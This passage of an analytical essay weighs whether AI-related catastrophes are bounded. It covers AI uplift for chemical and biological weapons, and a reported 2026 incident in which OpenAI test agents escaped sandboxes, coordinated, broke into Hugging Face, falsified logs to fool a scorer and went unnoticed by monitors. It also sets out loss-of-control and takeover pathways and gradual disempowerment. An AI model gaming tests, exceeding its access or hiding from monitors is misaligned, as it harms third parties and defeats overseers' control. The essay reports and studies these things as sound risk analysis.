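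A real attacker would face different conditions. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using a language model, and an attacker could practise for much longer. Models have also improved since the trial. As of October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable trial with that year's models.

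*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to learn from written instructions, as a barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One man's success doesn't show how many others would fail, and chemistry may be easier to learn from instructions than biology. But the trial gives the argument some support, since nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks, five of them without a language model.

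A small increase in attackers' chance of success could also matter much more for contagious pathogens than for chemical weapons. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt an attack. If each has a 10% chance of killing 13 people with chemicals, the expected toll is 26 deaths a year. If each instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 14.9 million, the expected toll is nearly 300,000 a year. A language model that made every attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed would add about 10 deaths a year from chemical attacks, or nearly 120,000 from pathogen attacks. These probabilities are invented, and the 1.4 comes from single laboratory tasks, not whole attacks.

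### Known weapons and novel weapons

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Anthropic's two capability thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the few experts a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon.

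In September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, partly as a precaution, and concluded it had not reached CB-2. The model scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 0.22. It also passed the company's mark of 0.80 on two longer virology tasks, with scores of 0.81 and 0.87. But high scores on written tests do not show that a novice could do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their high scores on tests of this kind.

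Anthropic also asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The biology experts gave it a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third expert gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. There were too few raters to tell whether the model helps more with chemistry or with biology.

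Another exercise is harder to reconcile with the CB-2 finding. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five biologists were experts in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the experts' teams, and the best team without an expert beat a team with one on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise could not test this because every team used it.

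Anthropic based its conclusion on other weaknesses. The model rarely came up with new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would notice, including figures wrong by a factor of ten or more. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence independently, points out that the CB-2 finding depends mostly on human assessments of these weaknesses. A later model could overcome them without any single test score showing that it had crossed the threshold. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report had already emphasised that AI's scientific advances had heightened the threat of new biological weapons.

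The two thresholds separate known weapons from novel ones, which is a different division from the one between chemicals and contagious pathogens.

| | Chemicals and non-contagious pathogens | Contagious pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapon (CB-1) | The attacker's supply limits the harm | Potentially unbounded, though vaccines, tests or some immunity may already exist |
| Novel weapon (CB-2) | The attacker's supply still limits the harm, though doctors may not recognise the cause | Potentially unbounded, with fewer defences in place at the start |

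A model that helps someone spread a known pandemic disease falls under CB-1 even though the harm has no reliable limit, while one that helps a team invent a new poison falls under CB-2 even though the harm is reliably limited. Novelty matters for contagious pathogens because people have had no chance to prepare a vaccine or acquire immunity, but it makes much less difference to the size of the largest possible chemical event.

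The thresholds are more useful for judging how many people could carry out an attack. CB-1 concerns a large group with modest skills, and CB-2 a small group with plenty of money. Estimating the risk also requires knowing what limits the harm if an attack succeeds. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it made biological weapons a major initial focus because of their potential consequences.

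### The Belfer Center's study of AI-enabled terrorism

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" on AI-enabled terrorism, a study that imagines a disaster in advance to work out how to prevent it. Co-author Stephen Casper explained the study in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The study counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Tokyo attack would probably qualify because of the number of people it seriously injured, so predicting a major incident doesn't mean predicting an unsurvivable one.

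Casper thinks there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is less certain about chemical and biological attacks than about cyberattacks, because there is less open research on them and no major incident has happened yet. But he says the people involved in an attack in India consulted AI models about making poisons.

Casper expects most of the danger to come from closed models with weak safeguards and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations and block suspicious users. Removing the safeguards from an open model costs a few thousand dollars at most, and he says about 15,000 models without safeguards are available on one website. He estimates that open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. If so, safeguards on a closed model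 may delay access to a dangerous capability by only a few months.

Safeguards on closed models can fail too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026. The number of chats measures the size of the gap, but it doesn't establish whether anyone used the gap to plan an attack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) does list biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

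*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers it likely that capable AI agents will increase both the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism and the share that succeed. It is less sure that they will make attacks more severe, because attackers still face physical obstacles, but it says the effect could be much larger than it estimates, particularly for biological attacks. A chemical attacker has to overcome these obstacles for every additional victim, whereas someone who releases a contagious pathogen has to overcome them only until the disease is spreading on its own.

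### Could many small attacks add up?

So far, terrorists' use of AI looks more like gradual improvement than sudden change. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds limited evidence that AI has significantly increased what terrorists can do, and notes that they have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

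Small improvements to an armed group's weapons or tactics can still get people killed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram, who said the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and security. According to the article, these uses have not yet led to a catastrophic attack. The interviews can't show how many of the group's killings would have happened without AI.

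Many chemical attacks could add up to a large death toll even though each one is limited. In the First World War, armies supported by national chemical industries killed about 90,000 people with gas in three and a half years. Suppose a developer releases a model without safeguards, and it helps a thousand groups carry out attacks as deadly as the one in Tokyo. These attacks would count as one event because they share a cause. Together they would kill 13,000 people, about as many as die on the world's roads in four days, and the fear and injuries would add much more harm. But each group would still need its own materials and members, and the police could respond after the first attacks.

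Terrorists have had little success with biological attacks, so the case for taking such attacks more seriously rests on what might become possible. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* observes that after the attacks of September 2001, terrorists experimented only with crude chemical and biological weapons that killed few people, despite the American government's fears. It argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens that earlier militants could not, and takes the danger more seriously because AI industry leaders are raising the alarm. Those leaders know their models well, but they also gain when people believe the models are powerful, so laboratory trials are better evidence.

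Concentrating only on pandemics would carry its own risks. An opinion article in Time warns that safety systems designed to detect only the worst threats will miss more probable ones, and that someone who explores a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. One group may try both, as Aum Shinrikyo did, though its first attempts were biological and the weapon that worked was sarin, a chemical agent.

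## Is loss of control over an AI system a bounded accident or an unsurvivable one?

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Unlike a terrorist attack, it can happen without anyone intending harm. Most everyday mistakes by AI agents are not losses of control, because someone can switch the agent off. A sudden loss of control differs from a gradual loss of human influence, and from people using AI to seize power.

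The argument that such a failure could be unsurvivable has four premises:

1. An AI system acts against its operators' aims.
2. It resists correction, or copies itself to computers they do not control.
3. It outmatches the response of companies, governments and other AI systems.
4. The result is permanent.

A single event must meet all four conditions to cause ruin. If someone is certain of the first and gives each of the others a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, their estimate of the chance of ruin is 12.5%. If they give each of the others 10% instead, it is 0.1%. Modest disagreements about each condition therefore produce very different chances of ruin, which helps explain why informed people's estimates of the danger vary so much.

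Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the whole argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that engineers can learn from the failures of weak systems. But they argue that engineers will eventually have to apply those lessons to a system that could kill everyone, and that the first decisive failure will leave nobody to try again. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. Any number of small failures could come first, and the comparison is alarming only if the lessons from them do not carry over to the stronger system.

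### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in these tests escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

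Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

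Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and their written reasoning shows they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check they were trying to get around.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and access to the company's messaging system. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the attack involved about 17,600 actions and that the agents reached five customer datasets, but that no altered software went out to users.

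Most of the attack faded on 12 July, partly because the runs of many agents, including all the main coordinators, had ended. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI raised its own alarm on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. It then stopped the tests and quarantined the main model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for the stolen credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

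The news led Anthropic to check its past tests. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports that the company found three cases it had not noticed before, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Anthropic said the breaches dated back as far as April, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute has reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. The break-ins alone can't provide a rate like this, about one action for every six runs, but it may not apply to agents in ordinary use, which have different tasks and safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. In one, a Claude agent tried to manipulate people during a test the UK institute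 had permitted.

### Do AI systems act against their operators' aims?

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in, although their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so a single flaw in it could affect nearly all of them.

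The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had left out protections it uses in its products. When it later ran similar tests with the standard ChatGPT set-up, the agents' tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Even that may not be enough for a company that runs many agents. If the rate fell from 1 run in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a company with a million runs a day would still have 100 attacks a day.

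### Do they resist correction or copy themselves?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents did not copy themselves off OpenAI's computers. Their weights, the numbers that make up a model, stayed there, so OpenAI could stop the agents by ending their runs.

In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a much simpler program that was harder to stop. It was meant to measure the size of the early internet by copying itself from machine to machine, but because of a bug it overwhelmed about 6,000 machines, roughly 10% of the network, and Morris could not stop it. Fowler compares the AI breaches to a virus escaping from a laboratory, but an escaped virus is so dangerous because it multiplies, and the agents of 2026 did not multiply outside.

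The agents did get around obstacles, though. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt a system they had overloaded, which happened to erase an earlier message board. By 8 July, the agents had set up another.

The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. The tests were small, and the agents' reasoning shows that they were targeting the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same inquiry, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But human investigators read the same transcripts, so more skillful tampering could mislead them too.

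### Do they outmatch the response?

OpenAI was slow to respond, but the agents did not defeat its response. An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, 68 days before the alarm that led OpenAI to stop the tests. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

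OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not use it in the tests that went wrong. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This suggests that the company could have prevented the attack with tools it already had. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, and these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, or agents that concealed their reasoning, would be harder to detect.

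The delay also weakens the hope that people will learn enough from small failures to prevent a large one. OpenAI had two months of small failures but did not learn from them until after a break-in at another company.

### Could the result be permanent?

Nothing in 2026 came close to a permanent loss of control. Hugging Face cannot make its leaked data secret again, but the loss was small.

AI systems need electricity, chips and repairs, and people still provide all of these. A system that killed those people would soon stop running. To take control permanently, it would have to control robots that could do the work, or keep enough people working for it, whether they knew it or not.

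One possible path to losing control of AI systems starts inside an AI company, where agents hide from the company's monitors and use its computers for their own purposes. They then interfere with the training of later models so that these models help them, while the company hands over more of its work. By the time governments and armies depend on the company's systems, people may no longer be able to switch them off safely. Agents have already broken into a developer's own computers, but there is no public evidence of the later steps. People would have a chance to notice at each step, so this path depends on their missing every chance.

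### Ordinary accidents or early warnings?

Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the break-ins as a familiar kind of accident. Its title comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that very complex systems will have accidents even under flawless management. The paper says people should treat such accidents as a gift when they can work out what happened. After the Morris worm, the United States set up its first computer emergency response team within weeks, though a wider international network took until about 2005.

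Other observers also found ordinary causes. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* attributes the incident to poor oversight. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

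On the other reading, these incidents are early cases, nobody knows how severe the worst could be, and the range of possible harm shifts as the models change. OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot" and says many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have similar abilities.

The factors that limited the damage in July help us choose between these readings. The model's weights stayed on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Each agent had a limited budget, so its run eventually ended. The agents were trying to pass a test, so they had little reason to do more damage once Hugging Face turned out to hold nothing useful.

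The last of these limits was luck, since nobody had made sure that misbehaving agents would pursue a harmless goal. The budgets helped, but some agents passed their work on to others before their own runs ended. The off switch is the most dependable of the three, as long as the model's weights stay where they are and somebody notices the problem in time.

The breaches so far were therefore bounded. Loss of control over a system that can copy itself elsewhere and hide is potentially unbounded, because nobody has identified a reliable way to stop it. It would help to know how far the July agents would have gone. According to The Decoder, METR wants future inquiries to cover whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances.

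### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that people can stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but remained tools. Their analysis excludes military AI.

The essay begins by arguing that AI will spread slowly, because a new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of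 cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system will have to work well on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with important decisions.

They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world around it. They accept that AI will probably become more capable indefinitely, but argue that people can limit its power by giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. They expect people who use AI to remain a match for AI acting alone in most areas. In particular, they predict AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

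Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system's aims differ disastrously from those of its developer or user, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk, because no measurement could settle its likelihood in the same way.

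In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the whole world to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system this literal-minded would fail much earlier, for example by stealing paperclips when someone sent it to buy them. A system might also pretend to be well behaved until it had enough power. They regard this deception as an engineering problem and say developers can detect it by examining a system's internals and using other AI systems.

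They propose to deal with catastrophic risk through resilience, by which they mean making shocks less likely to cause damage and limiting the damage when they do. They think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, so they prefer policies that would help regardless of whose view of the risk turns out to be right. These include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and stronger defences for software and other likely targets.

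They also favour competition and open models, and oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few companies. They argue that such policies would be hard to enforce and would leave many products sharing the same weaknesses. They acknowledge that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is possible, open models could make it harder to control, so they recommend that governments proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

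### Critics and clarifications

The Hugging Face break-in is evidence both for and against Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They wrote that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but this attack came from a model still in development. The agents also got access to Hugging Face by breaking in, not by first proving reliable in less important work.

On the other hand, the 100-fold improvement with ordinary product safeguards supports the claim that developers can control a model whose aims are imperfect. OpenAI's fixes, including stricter isolation, tighter access and more monitoring, are also the kind the essay recommends.

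Critics raise several other objections:

- **Slow adoption proves little.** It may reflect the habits of institutions rather than any limit on AI, and a slow change can still end in a situation without precedent.
- **People may stop being useful partners.** Teams of humans and computers once beat the best chess programs, but the programs improved until the humans had nothing to add.
- **The risk is not like an asteroid.** It depends on the future choices of many developers and users, so research may be no more able to settle it than it can settle the risk of nuclear war.
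- **Competition rewards haste.** A company in a race may release a system before it has proved reliable.

Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. He thinks much depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He also argues that evolution probably didn't bring humans close to the best possible performance at tasks such as forecasting.

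In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply that Alexander misunderstood them. They count tools as part of human ability, so better AI also improves what people can do. They add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that their view does not depend on AI progress slowing down. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

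This reply is stronger for physical limits than for software ones. Any AI system, however capable, needs power stations and chip factories, which take years to build. But the limits that failed in July were software, and more capable systems are better at getting past software. Outside limits are therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI system could quickly win permanent control, but a weaker reason to expect it to stay where its developers put it.

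Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. On safety, they claim that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement.

### What would favour each side?

Some future observations would make ruin seem less likely, and others more likely.

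| What to watch | Evidence for a bounded accident | Evidence for possible ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers notice misbehaviour within hours | Breaches go on for months, or outsiders find them first |
| Concealment | Agents' tampering stays crude and easy to spot | Agents hide their actions from human investigators |
| Shutdown | Agents stop when told to, even in the middle of a task | Agents keep working after their operators try to stop them |
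| Copying | Weights stay on the developer's computers | A model copies itself to computers that nobody in charge can switch off |
| Damage | Losses stay small as models improve | Losses grow with each generation of models |
| AI research | Progress still depends on people and slow experiments | AI systems design better ones with little human help |

The two predictions in *AI as Normal Technology* offer a further test. If AI clearly beat trained teams at forecasting elections, or regularly persuaded people to act against their own interests, there would be less reason to think that people with AI tools can match AI alone. Persuasion counts only if people make a real sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor discount experiments in which people change their minds or give a small sum to charity, since many people do that anyway.

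A fall in reported incidents could mean either that agents are behaving better or that they are hiding misbehaviour better. Developers could distinguish the two by planting known misbehaviour in their own systems and counting how often their monitors catch it. If the monitors caught 95 of 100 planted cases, a year with few reported incidents would be good evidence that agents were behaving better, but it would be very weak evidence if they caught only 20.

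## Can many small AI harms add up to a catastrophe?

A limit on the damage from one event does not limit the number of events. Many survivable losses can still lead to ruin if they use up something society needs in order to recover.

### Two ways of adding up

Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, but they do not stop engineers from building safer roads or hospitals from treating the next victims. Society's ability to cope stays about the same from year to year. Losses from most fraud also add up without reducing that ability.

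Other harms make later harms more difficult to deal with. In the Robodebt and Dutch benefits affairs, courts, journalists and parliaments eventually forced officials to stop. A country could survive many such scandals while those institutions worked, but perhaps not if each scandal left them weaker. Something similar happened on a small scale in October 2026, when so many organisations suffered cyberattacks that repair specialists had to turn victims away. Specialists become available again when they finish a job, but trust in evidence, or a skill that nobody has practised for a generation, may take far longer to restore.

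In a simple model, a stock of trust, skill or working institutions starts at 100, its maximum, and can regain 5 units a year. If harms remove 4 units a year, the stock recovers fully every year, but if they remove 6, it loses a net 1 unit a year and runs out in a century.

Losses may also grow as the stock shrinks. For example, people who no longer trust the news are easier to deceive again. The last three rows of the table assume that each year's loss rises by 1 unit for every 20 units already missing. Two of those rows also include a sudden shock at the start.

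| Basic loss per year | Loss grows as stock shrinks? | Initial shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | None | Stock stays at 100 |
| 6 | No | None | Empty after 100 years |
| 6 | Yes | None | Empty in the 37th year |
| 4 | Yes | 10 | Full again within 15 years |
| 4 | Yes | 30 | Empty in the 43rd year |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the yearly loss alone does not determine the outcome. The last two rows have the same basic loss, but only the larger shock takes the stock past the point where losses outpace recovery.

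### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar argument about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent decline. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts a decisive catastrophe, caused by one abrupt event, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a permanent collapse. She compares the accumulative kind to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the same distinction and lists mass unemployment and the erosion of knowledge among the accumulative risks.

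Her main example is a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life. Personalised propaganda has made reasoned public debate nearly impossible. Criminals attack through household devices, and people cannot tell whether a message really comes from a friend. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves, and AI systems unfairly single out some citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The world economy has split into two blocs, one led by the United States and the other centred on China.

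Society still functions at this point. The collapse then follows in five steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, already unstable, crash, and people protest and riot.
3. Years of fakes and propaganda have left people too divided to restore order.
4. AI systems in health care and communications make more errors under the unfamiliar conditions.
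5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The third step matters most to the accumulative argument, because no single fake could have caused that much distrust, but together the fakes prevent people from repairing the damage. The first step is less helpful, because losing power on three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. A scenario with a smaller trigger would test the argument better.

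Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. She points to Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most of society recovered.

### Gradual disempowerment

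*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of human influence that requires neither a sudden shock nor an AI system that seeks power. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, the systems can run without people, and people's ability to steer them weakens.

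People can buy what they want mainly because someone pays them to work. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose business to those that replaced theirs. People would also have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to take over. In the milder version, people would remain comfortable but have little say in what the economy produces. In the extreme version, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet basic needs.

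An ideology that destroys the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which has limited the harm that ideas can do. AI systems that create and spread ideas among themselves could remove this limit, because a belief could then flourish without human believers.

States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that needs an educated workforce has reason to pay for schools, and one that needs soldiers cannot ignore what they will refuse to do. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one that relies on oil revenue and can neglect its citizens. Automated police and surveillance would also make protest less effective.

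Each of these changes could speed up the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and winning over the public. Attempts to fix one problem may worsen another. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reply to critics, warns against assuming that the state will always rescue the economy or that culture will restrain the state, since all of them come to rely less on people.

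### Who would lose power?

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper, Tom Davidson objects that people could lose their wages without losing all economic power. Some people would still own companies and land, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. People with money would also still decide which films, songs and ideas succeed. He thinks it is more likely that a few people will end up with most of the power. He guesses that if developers can make AI systems reliably serve human interests, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong aims.

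Kulveit and colleagues give a historical reason to doubt that owners would stay in control. English aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett uses the same example against their argument, pointing out that people do not generally regard the aristocrats' decline as bad.

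The aristocrats lost influence to other people, who still needed food, homes and a working society, whereas AI systems might not need any of these. But the aristocrats' example does not show that owners would lose everything, or that AI systems would own the wealth instead. Davidson's objection therefore weakens the claim that all of humanity would lose control, though it gives little reassurance to people who own nothing.

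He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since AI systems that reliably served people's interests might make better decisions than people do. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that each system could follow its instructions while the economy as a whole moved away from what people want.

### Is there time to correct a slow harm?

Davidson argues that a gradual loss of control gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from AI. A sudden loss might not allow a second attempt, so he suggests working on sudden dangers first.

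The stock model supports part of this argument. If the basic loss is 6 units a year and losses grow as the stock shrinks, the stock takes 36 years to run out. But cutting the basic loss back to 4 is enough for recovery only during the first 14 years, and a year later the stock still stands at 78. After 30 years, people would have to cut the basic loss below 1.7. A slow harm leaves time to correct it only if people notice it early and are willing to act while most things still work.

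People may not notice small harms adding up. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that people find a single catastrophe easier to imagine and discuss than harm that builds up through daily use. The speculative *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that keep rushing to help failing industries while people slowly lose their role in the economy. Neither paper shows that AI harms will build up unnoticed, but people did use DDT for decades before the evidence of its harm was clear.

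Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human work. A country that did this alone might fall behind its rivals, so they think international coordination would be necessary. Even in his best case for the gradual scenario, Davidson imagines people who have time to change course but don't want to. They choose flattering AI systems over truthful ones and adopt beliefs that excuse what is happening.

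### Societies have adapted before

Previous technologies also destroyed jobs and unsettled politics, but people found new work and wrote new laws. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest, whereas AI may eventually do the rest too. Their argument depends on how much human work AI can replace, including physical work.

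In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team treat people as onlookers. He says their scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also doubts that the United States, China and the European Union would all follow the same path, given their different laws and institutions.

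The criticism is a little too strong for Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path includes partial recoveries. But it identifies a real gap, since neither paper estimates how quickly societies recover, and that rate matters as much as the losses in the stock model. If people responded to growing losses by raising the recovery rate from 5 to 7, a steady loss of 6 would do no lasting damage.

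However, resistance does not guarantee a good outcome. The machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and Jedlička expects that conflict over AI could turn violent or strengthen the people already in power. He also warns of survivorship bias, because the societies that adapted to past upheavals are the ones that survived, and their record may make success look easier than it was.

### What has anyone measured?

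The gradual argument is hard to test. In its milder form, the economy grows and people feel well off, so ordinary signs of prosperity cannot refute it. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the *gradual disempowerment* post wanted more concrete scenarios and factual claims. Kasirzadeh concedes that researchers still need to work out which thresholds matter and build models they can check against data.

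Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, AI's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular culture that people create. Such measurements could produce evidence against the theory, which would look much weaker if AI did a large part of the world's work for many years while wages and voters' influence held steady.

The most direct measurement so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it.

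Even a low rate can affect many people. The researchers note that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week and the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, there would be 800,000 such conversations a week. But most of the study measures the potential for harm, because the researchers usually could not see what users did afterwards.

Moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, so it may reflect a change in who gave feedback. Users rated the moderate or severe cases more favorably than average, which suggests that companies cannot rely on complaints to reveal the problem. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

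In the model's terms, the study estimates one small part of the yearly loss. It does not measure how well people recover, or whether courts, elections and workplaces are losing the ability to correct mistakes. So it gives a reason to keep measuring, but it cannot show that society is on either of the paths Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe.

### What a limit on each event guarantees

A reliable limit guarantees that society will survive any one event, but not all of them together, because the total harm also depends on how often events happen. If each event reduces the stock by 1 unit, a sixth event each year is enough to start a steady decline. AI can add that sixth event by making attempts cheaper, even if no event gets larger.

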